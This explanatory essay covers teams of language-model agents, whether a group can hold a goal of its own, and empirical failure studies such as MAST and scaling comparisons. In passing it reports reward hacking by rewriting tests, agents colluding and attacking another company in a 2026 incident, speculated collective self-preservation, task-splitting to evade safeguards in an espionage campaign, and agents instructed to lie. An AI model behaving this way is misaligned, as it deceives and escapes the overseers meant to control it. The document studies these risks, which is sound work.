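# What Teams of Language-Model Agents Have Done, and Whether It Shows Goals Belonging to the System

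## Agent teams and the idea of a goal held by the system

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by using software tools and responding to the results. Developers now run these agents in groups that divide the work among themselves. People give each group a task, such as repairing a website or running a shop. Some researchers suspect that a group could also come to steer towards an outcome that nobody asked for and that no single member pursues. Others expect groups of limited agents to remain tools, however capable the groups become. Experiments, products and accidents offer some evidence, but much of it can be interpreted in several ways.

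### One agent, then several

The core of an agent is a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome, then starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so it does not count as an agent. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and turns the results back into text for the model's next step. Scaffolding is the code, prompts, memory files and tools around the model that make it an agent. (Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" more narrowly, for the tools and memory, and call the software that runs the loop a "harness".) Most scaffolding also keeps a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's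 messages, reasoning and actions. Investigators start with the trace when they want to know why an agent did something.

When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that people would associate its outputs with planning if a human had produced them. They make no claim about whether the agent understands or intends anything.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others do, for example by sending messages or by reading and writing files in a shared folder. The agents can be instances of the same model, each with its own context, which is the text available to it at that moment.

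Suppose the owner of an online bookshop wants the site to sell gift vouchers and gives the job to a coding agent, the orchestrator, which splits up the work and assigns it to a team. The example is invented, but the team works as described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool. The owner mentions in passing that vouchers must never expire. The orchestrator reads the site's code and adds three tasks to a shared list: build the voucher records, build the checkout form, and test the two together. The test depends on the other two tasks, so no agent can claim it until both are complete.

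The orchestrator then starts three subagents and gives each a piece of the work. (Anthropic calls these workers "teammates" and keeps "subagent" for a simpler worker that mainly reports back to its caller.) Each one loads the project's general files and gets a short prompt from the orchestrator, but it does not get the orchestrator's conversation with the owner. If the orchestrator leaves the remark about expiry out of the prompt, the agent that builds the voucher records won't know about it and may well add an expiry date, because vouchers often have one.

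The three then work in parallel. A subagent that finishes a task takes the next free one, and a file lock stops two of them from taking the same task. They can message each other through mailbox files on the owner's computer. The software labels these messages as coming from another agent, so that no agent can pass on a permission that only the owner may give. When a subagent stops, its final answer goes to the orchestrator, which combines the results and reports to the owner.

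Workers get so little information by design. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to a similar feature in its coding tool Codex, explains that notes, logs and command output can bury useful information in a long conversation and make the model less reliable. It recommends keeping requirements and decisions with the main agent and having subagents return summaries. Anthropic's simpler subagents each have their own context and instructions, and users can restrict their tools. The design has spread quickly among programmers. In March 2026, the developer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven coding products that supported it. Outside coding, few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026.

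### Where the goal is

In the bookshop team, only the owner is certain to have the whole aim. The orchestrator has most of it, and each subagent has a fragment. "The team's goal" could therefore refer to several things, which diverge when something changes.

In the simplest case, a human operator has the goal, and the agents need not share it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people divided a harmful aim into harmless-looking tasks for different agents. A system can therefore serve an aim that its individual agents do not recognize, although in this case people had assigned the aim.

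A goal can also be in a prompt, such as the owner's request or an instruction that the orchestrator writes for a subagent. Rewriting a prompt redirects the agent that receives it and leaves the rest of the team unchanged. Over a long job, an agent may gradually depart from the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift.

The task list, however, can outlast the agents. In Anthropic's system, the list stays on disk when a session ends. Resuming the session restores the tasks but not the teammates, so the orchestrator has to start new teammates. The voucher project could then continue with agents that had no part in planning it, and someone who slipped a task into the file would redirect them all.

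A model also acquires dispositions in training, before anyone writes a prompt. If training rewarded a model for code that passes tests, the model may tend to make tests pass by any available means, including rewriting them. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Every instance of the model has the same tendency, and no file on the owner's computer records it. Training can also shape how agents treat one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay, reports that OpenAI attributes some of the deference between agents in its July 2026 incident to training for the subagent role. In that incident, agents that were supposed to work separately joined forces and attacked another company.

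A system's goal is hardest to detect when it arises from how the agents divide the work. Suppose one agent building a bookshop's website must resubmit its code until a second agent approves it, and the second must reject anything that fails a test. Neither is told to cut features. Yet if the easiest way to pass is to drop whatever is awkward to test, the pair will keep removing features, including new ones the owner requests. Reading each agent's instructions separately would not reveal this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention a related case from machine learning, in which an "actor" that picks actions without looking ahead and a "critic" that only scores them can together form an algorithm capable of long-term planning.

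### Tools, or the makings of an agent

Before language-model agents of this kind existed, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that we should expect tools. It pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, with agents as one product among others. Drexler disputed the assumption that a system of very capable rational agents amounts to a single big agent.

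The argument begins with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent behaves as though it assigned a number u(o) to every outcome o and always chose the action a with the highest expected value, the sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × u(o). Drexler argues that a system can easily meet these conditions without having large ambitions. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally or acts only once. A translation program can be excellent at its task without pursuing anything beyond translating the text it is given.

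Several such agents do not add up to a single agent either. There is no standard way to combine their utilities into a utility function u for the group, since any weighting of them is arbitrary. Game theory also shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some available alternative. A single agent maximising a positively weighted sum of their utilities would not choose that outcome. Some conflict between agents is useful, since a client may want one agent to propose and another to attack the proposal. The client can also choose which agents to consult, and treating the set as one entity leaves out this choice. Drexler concludes that it would be strange to expect services to "necessarily or naturally collapse into utility-maximizing AI agents".

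"Not necessarily" is a modest conclusion. Drexler adds that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, that there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study. One argument for seeing these systems as tools has also weakened since 2019. Drexler held that designers can cleanly avoid collusion (coordination between agents that the people running them do not want) because, for example, a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. The agents in the bookshop team can do both, although what he wrote about narrow tasks still describes them well.

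In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues take up the possibility that Drexler left open. They call a behaviour emergent when a complex whole exhibits it but none of its parts does individually. For example, it makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts the colony's behaviour very well. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to something only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their example for AI is a set of moderation programs on a social network, each of which filters unwelcome posts or raises engagement. Together, these programs might push users' political views in a consistent direction. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents that come to rely on one another could act as a group to preserve themselves, even if no member would do so alone.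 Software agents may develop such group behaviour more easily than insects because they can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour.

The report had no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of the subject "quite speculative" and point out that their section on it is the only one without a case study. The closest example they found was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control. This example shows that such behavior can arise in simple machines following simple rules, but not how often or why.

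The two reports agree that a collective agent is possible but differ on whether it is likely enough to organise research around. In early 2025, neither side could point to a team of language-model agents that settled the question. Anderson, who works for the foundation that published the Hammond report, argues that the incidents of the past year have borne out the report's warnings. He calls some of his claims about the OpenAI incident speculative because outside investigations were still running when he wrote.

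### Five explanations for what a group does

A group can do something surprising without having a goal of its own. Four other explanations are possible, and an invented case set in the bookshop can illustrate each.

| Explanation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal carried out | The agents pursue an aim that people gave the system through instructions or scoring, perhaps by unwelcome means. | The owner asks for higher voucher sales, and the team puts a pop-up on every page. |
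| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible aims fail to fit their actions together. | Two agents edit the same checkout file, and the later version wipes out the earlier one. |
| Correlated behaviour | Agents act alike because they share a model and a situation, without influencing one another. | Three agents with no contact all skip the same slow test. |
| Contagion | A belief or behaviour spreads from agent to agent through messages or shared files. | One agent notes in a shared file that the tests are broken, and the others stop running them. |
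| Emergent goal | The group steers towards an outcome that nobody assigned. | Each time the owner blocks one way of prolonging the project, the team finds another, though no agent has that aim. |

A group has an emergent goal if it meets two conditions. First, it has a system-level goal, meaning an outcome that it steers towards when circumstances change and that predicts its behaviour better than its members' separate aims do. Formal definitions of a collective agent are attempts to make this condition exact. Second, nobody assigned the goal. A voucher team that loses its server, finds another and finishes the job may well have a system-level goal, but that goal isn't emergent, because the owner assigned it.

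Correlated behaviour and contagion are easy to confuse because both end with many agents doing the same thing. Anderson distinguishes ideas spreading between agents from a shared environment, such as a company's code base, affecting all the agents that work in it. A misleading comment in a shared file can cause either. It is contagion if an agent wrote the comment, and correlated behaviour if the code's owner wrote it and every agent reacted in the same way. The difference matters for prevention because blocking messages would stop some contagion but would not fix a flaw that every instance has from the start. Reid and colleagues list a shared base model as a risk factor because agents built on it have the same blind spots.

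More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An orchestrator's misreading of an assigned goal may spread through the task list, and agents that pick up a habit from one another may then steer as a group. Anderson finds this overlap in the OpenAI incident. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse (contagion), or the group may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members.

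## Tests for whether a group acts as one agent

Philosophers asked whether groups such as courts, companies and states can be agents long before the question arose for software. They use "agent" for anything that acts on goals, whether or not it contains a language model. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in line with both.

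List's test for whether a group has a goal of its own is whether the best explanation of the group's behaviour has to include that goal. The test is needed because a statement such as "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" may only be shorthand for the intentions of managers and shareholders. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as rational actors, and international relations scholars do the same with states, which is a provisional reason to think these goals are real. Ascribing a common goal to the pedestrians on a street, by contrast, would explain nothing. Coordination is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers.

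### When a group accepts what its members reject

If a group's judgements always matched those of most members, there would be little need to speak of the group's own. List developed the theory with Philip Pettit, whose *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses a court of three judges to show how a group's judgements can differ from those of most members. By law, the defendant is liable only if negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care.

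| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each judge reasons correctly. The defendant is not liable if the court counts votes on liability itself, but is liable if the court counts votes on each of the two underlying questions and applies the law to the results, even though two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. The two methods give different verdicts because only Judge C is in the majority on both questions.

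A group that votes separately on three questions can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee says yes to two questions and no to a different third one. Every question therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group accepts the sacrifice, although each member rejects it because of the one question they answered no to.

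Pettit concludes that a group can either follow its members on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or keep its own views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. This choice is hard to avoid over time, because past decisions accumulate and eventually imply an answer to a new question. Pettit considers a group that holds itself to its earlier judgements to be a subject in its own right.

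However, the example works only if the judges vote sincerely. Judge A, who thinks the defendant should go free, can vote no on causation. That question then fails two to one, and the court reaches the verdict most of its judges favoured. There is also some empirical evidence against Pettit's conclusion. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first test of whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds, and finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. On that account, the dilemma is a problem for people who design institutions and doesn't settle what kinds of minds exist.

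A short script could produce this gap in a team of language-model agents by putting two questions to three agents, counting the answers and announcing a decision that most of them reject. At best, this gives the team something like a belief of its own, but not yet a goal.

### Predicting a group when something changes

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a collective agent by behaviour alone. A group counts as one if a simpler model, in which a single goal-directed actor replaces several members, correctly predicts what the group does. The prediction has to hold both in normal running and under interventions, such as a change in what an action leads to.

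The definition starts from a detailed causal model of the group. This model contains what happens, such as actions and their results, and also the mechanisms behind it, such as each member's policy and the rules of the environment. A member is an agent with the utility function *u* if its policy maximises the expected value of *u* whatever the other mechanisms are. (The definition allows for other standards of rationality.) The analyst then builds a simplified model with two translations: τ turns detailed outcomes into simplified ones, and ω does the same for interventions. The simplified model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that the translation covers,

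P(τ(outcomes) after *y*, detailed model) = P(outcomes after ω(*y*), simplified model).

The test is to change the real group and summarise the result, then apply a summary of the same change to a simple model that represents the group as a single actor. The model passes if the two results match. If it passes and its single actor meets the definition of an agent, the group is a collective agent.

The worked example is the actor-critic pair that Hammond's earlier report also mentions. The actor can take action 0 or action 1, and the world then ends up in state 0 or state 1. Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. State 0 brings a reward with probability 0.1, and state 1 with probability 0.8. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the paper.)

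1. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its utility is higher the smaller its squared error. Its best prediction for action 0 is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. For action 1 it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73.
2. The actor takes the action with the higher predicted reward, which is action 1. Its utility is the critic's prediction, and the reward itself plays no part in it.
3. Someone now swaps the rewards, so that state 0 pays with probability 0.8 and state 1 with probability 0.1. The critic's best predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0.

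Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for any values of these probabilities, a model with one actor that maximises reward predicts the choice both before and after the swap. Yet neither part has the reward as its utility. This resolves a puzzle about such systems: the pair steers the state, although a standard method of reading incentives from causal diagrams suggests that neither part has a reason to influence it.

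The translation in this example covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic. If someone broke the critic so that it scored the worse action higher, the actor would follow the bad scores and the one-actor model would fail. Whether a group counts as an agent therefore depends on which interventions the simple model has to predict correctly. The pair is also not an example of an emergent goal, since people design such systems to collect reward.

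Giving all members the same utility does not make them one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because an agent that switches alone would get nothing, so modeling them as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction becomes correct if each agent correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

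### Five countries and a thousand voters

Few real groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close such a model can come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country sets its level of pollution by a vote. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. People thus gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from everyone's.

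The researchers lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new pollution levels. They tried to predict these levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned to translate a change in citizens' preferences into a change in the countries' preferences from 1,000 such changes. The researchers tested it on 500 more changes and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the old levels.

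| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

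Success under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is mathematically guaranteed because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility. Each country is therefore a single agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance. Under random dictator, a country's preferences change with every draw, so there is no stable aim for the model to learn.

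The same thousand citizens took part under all three rules, so the rule alone determined whether their countries behaved like agents. In a team of language-model agents, the corresponding rule is in the scaffolding, which sets who proposes, who approves and whose answer counts. The simulation is only a proof of concept because the researchers set the groups' boundaries themselves and assumed the form of the countries' utilities. An investigator of a real system has to discover both.

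### Too many goals fit

Without further conditions, anything counts as an agent. For example, we can give a brick a utility function that has the same value for every outcome, so whatever the brick does is optimal. This description never makes a false prediction, but only because it rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its way of acting differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

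That excludes the brick but leaves a harder problem, which is that many different goals fit the same behaviour. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour call this the identifiability problem. The pair of coding agents that keeps dropping features that are awkward to test might be aiming to pass tests, keep the program small or finish early, and all three aims predict the same cuts. A feature that needs a lot of code but is easy to test would help to separate them, since only the first aim favours keeping it. Other goals would still fit, and no finite record of behaviour excludes them all.

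The theory can also rule out collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group whose members all have fixed policies cannot adapt as a whole, and so is not a non-trivial agent, if the simplified model of the group meets three conditions. The model must be exact, every change it allows must correspond to some possible change in the real system, and it must preserve every distinction in the information on which its single actor acts. A member's policy is fixed if it stays the same when other policies or the rules of the environment change. For example, a thermostat responds to temperature, but its policy is fixed because it would go on switching in the same way if someone wired it to a cooler instead of a heater.

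It is unclear whether language models have fixed policies. A model's weights usually stay the same throughout a job, yet the model may act differently after reading a message that a rule has changed. The theorem may apply if the analyst treats the message as one more input to a fixed policy, but not if the analyst treats the changed behaviour as a new policy. Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to language-model agents, for instance to check whether two models meant to debate each other are colluding, but they report no such test. The framework's models also describe strategies that have already settled, and leave out the learning and mutual adjustment that produce them.

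### A guessing game without communication

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran an experiment on groups of language models and used a statistical measure of coordination among their members. In the main version, ten instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they do not know how many others are playing or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

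Agents do worse in this game if they all behave alike. Suppose the target is 183 and all ten agents start at the midpoint of the range, 25. The total is 250, which is too high, so they all drop to 12 and the total falls to 120. If they keep halving the range in step, they end up switching between 18 and 19, with totals of 180 and 190. They can hit 183 only if some guess differently from others, for example if seven guess 18 and three guess 19.

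Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to consider, as a secondary approach, what the other agents might guess and to adjust one's own guesses to complement the group.

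The measure builds on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents, Riedl split the information that their current guesses carry about their next guesses into four parts:

I(both agents now; both agents next) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess would provide alone, while synergy is information that only the two guesses together provide. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch on each floor is on when the switches are in different positions, so knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on unless the other is also known. To test whether the agents' synergy exceeded chance, Riedl compared it with the synergy in shuffled copies of the same records.

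Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy between pairs of agents: 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and 18% with the added instruction to think about others. Riedl also tested how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error (the distance between its total and the target). After corrections for chance and for trends over time, the guesses predicted the error only in groups given the instruction to think about others. The members of these groups also differed most from one another.

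Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination (interaction β = 0.24, p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets the redundancy as alignment on the goal and the synergy as complementary roles, and treats the experiment as a model for testing claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts. This interpretation of Riedl's data adds no new evidence.

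The evidence of synergy depends on the method. One test was whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the members' separate guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than expected by chance, although the pooled tests were strongly positive. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, only the groups told to think about others failed one version of the pairwise test, and only those groups passed a stricter version.

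Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in at most 14% of games, while groups of the other models succeeded in 51% to 75%. With three of the four models, groups with personas alone did better than groups that also had the instruction. Agents built on the reasoning model Qwen3 got stuck in loops as they tried to reconcile the feedback with their own strategy, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess.

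### Why synergy is not a goal

Riedl describes synergy as a structural property of how parts relate to a whole and warns against reading sophisticated thought into it. Synergy can be present without any aim, as in the staircase lamp. In the game, groups with the plain prompt had plenty of synergy but little alignment between members. A population can likewise settle on a convention that serves no purpose of the group.

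Riedl assigned the groups their goal. Every prompt told the agent to help its group reach the number, and the third prompt also asked for the complementary behaviour that Riedl then looked for in the analysis. Riedl never moved the target or replaced some of the players mid-game, so the experiment does not show whether a group would have kept pursuing its target after either change. The experiment supports the explanation that agents carried out an assigned goal and miscoordinated where they failed.

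### Four questions for evidence from the field

The definitions suggest four questions to ask about a log of agents at work.

- Does the group change its means when something blocks it? A team that loses one route to an outcome and finds another is steering towards that outcome. A team that repeats the blocked step probably has a habit.
- Does the group keep its aim when new members replace old ones? If so, the aim may be in the task list or the division of work. Replacing an agent with another instance of the same model is a weak test, because the newcomer brings the same dispositions from training.
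- Does the group drop actions that stop serving the aim? If agents go on filing reports that no longer help anyone, the reports were a routine, and whatever they once achieved may have been a by-product.
- Does the group accept costs to its members? If every agent does well by its own instructions, their separate aims may explain everything. An agent that gives up its own task or score for a shared outcome is harder to explain in this way, unless someone told it to.

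Four positive answers would be good evidence of a system-level goal. Showing that the goal was emergent would also require checking that nobody assigned it through the prompts, the scoring or the models' training.

Passive observation only partly answers these questions. A log records only the obstacles and replacements that happened to occur, and often several things change at once. If a team moves to another server on the day its owner rewrites the prompt, an investigator may not be able to tell from the log which change altered its behaviour. To find out, they have to run the team again and change one thing at a time, by closing one route, replacing one member or making the supposed aim worthless. After an accident, this may require models, prompts and an environment that only the company involved has.

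## Teams given a fixed task: why they fail and when they succeed

Most agent teams work on a fixed task whose result can be scored, so their failures are easy to count. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, ran seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the tasks differed from system to system, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

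Some of the seven systems imitate a company. In ChatDev, agents play a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and take a program through design, coding and testing. In HyperAgent, a planner sends requests to agents that search, edit and run code. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agent teams, and the researchers used it for mathematics problems.

### Fourteen ways to fail

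Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, from five of the systems. They named failures as they saw them, without a preset list, until they found no new kinds in further traces. The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST.

Three annotators then labelled 15 of the traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

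κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. The human annotators' kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that they can find the true cause of a failure. OpenAI's model o1 then labelled all 1,642 traces. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, and it identified 77% of the failures that the experts had marked. The share of each type of failure is based mainly on o1's labels.

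| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
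| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one design failure, two AG2 agents were given a problem about ribbon and gift bows that left out the amount of ribbon. One agent, the assistant, correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved. Its partner sent a stock message telling it to continue and put the answer in a box. The assistant explained again and got the same message. AG2's original prompt had no instruction for problems with missing data. The researchers later tested a revised prompt that told the agents to return "None" in such cases.

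Failures between agents can look like ordinary bad reporting. HyperAgent, a team of agents, was fixing a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint printed a long technical error whenever a user typed an unknown option. The agent that searched the code found the function responsible and wrote a fix, but its message to the planner described the function and left out the fix. The planner then started investigating how to change the error handling.

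The clearest verification failure involves simple arithmetic. Sally's mean score over nine quizzes is 70, and the eight scores she remembers add up to 570, so the forgotten score must be 9 × 70 − 570 = 60. One of a pair of AG2 agents counted ten quizzes and got 130, and neither agent recounted. But checking does not always help. In another run, an agent that had wrongly calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours reviewed another agent's solution. It agreed that the sum came to 49, but criticised a nonexistent error and gave 14 as its final answer.

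Cemri and colleagues use "inter-agent misalignment" to mean breakdowns in communication and coordination between agents that have the same task, whereas in AI safety "misalignment" usually means that a system's aims conflict with what people want. Their term "withholding information" does not imply secrecy. In their example, an agent that operates a phone app does not tell its supervisor what format a username needs, the supervisor does not ask, and the logins keep failing. The most common failure in this group, an agent acting differently from its own reasoning, can also occur when an agent works alone.

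### Better design or better models

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organise the agents, and that better models alone will not remove them. To test this, they changed the prompts or the structure of two systems and kept the model the same.

| System and test | Original | Improved prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
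| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 mathematics problems | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

AG2's new structure had a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. In ChatDev, the new prompts let only senior agents close a discussion, because junior agents had been ending discussions early. ChatDev's new structure sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied the reviews.

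ChatDev completed 13 of the 32 programs instead of 8, the largest gain (15.6 percentage points). The sample is small, and ChatDev still failed at more than half of the programs, though some were as simple as a body-mass calculator. With GPT-4, the gain from AG2's new structure could be due to chance (p = 0.4).

The same researchers also have evidence that the model matters. They ran ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT, 100 times each with each of two open models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs but only 3 MetaGPT runs. With the weaker CodeLlama-7B, they failed in 97 ChatDev runs and 76 MetaGPT runs, so MetaGPT's design nearly eliminated the failure only with the stronger model.

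Most of the models in the collection, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about teams built on current ones. Some kinds of failure have persisted, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found that repeating steps was the most common failure in all three. Incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The difference had been much smaller in ChatDev, at 25% and 20%, so the harm done by a bad check seems to depend on the system around it.

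More recent models also trust one another too readily. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and had private files. Whether an agent contacted a colleague depended mostly on whether the task named the documents the colleague held. An agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had the file.

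No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When a false report like this spread through a team, the other agents accepted it and stopped trying, a form of contagion that requires only a mistaken message.

In some of the runs, agents lied because the researchers had instructed them to. In the security scenarios, the researchers gave one agent a private memo with a cover story and gave another agent the only evidence against it.

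A team's structure can also affect how it fails. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view. Agents arranged in a chain passed on weak evidence without checking it and ended with a confident probability. Each pattern comes from a single forecasting question. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a broader classification, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. This is a serious gap because MAST's annotators found communication failures in successful runs too.

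### When several agents beat one

A team's failures may not matter much if a single agent would have done worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

The experiments covered four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator. A decentralised team has none, and its members debate as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

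| Tasks | Least successful team | Most successful team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because several can read different documents at once, but planning in Minecraft does not. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to craft the wall, and a third to check an inventory that all of them could already see. When the budget is fixed, every message between agents leaves less of it for the task.

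Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent solved 62.9% of them and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the finding explains about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

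One result from this work is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. A separate measure compares failed tasks directly:

task-level amplification = (team's failure rate) / (single agent's failure rate).

In financial analysis, a single agent failed at 65.1% of the tasks and a centralised team at 36.9%, so the team failed 0.57 times as often. Overall, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, which is far below 17 times.

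A fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also removes a main reason for using a team, which is to use more computing power on one job in the same time. (Teams worked under other conditions in the AI Village's comparison of groups with single agents and in Anthropic's game-building swarms.) In 2026, several companies put far more computing power into a single project.

### Teams that wrote a compiler and a browser

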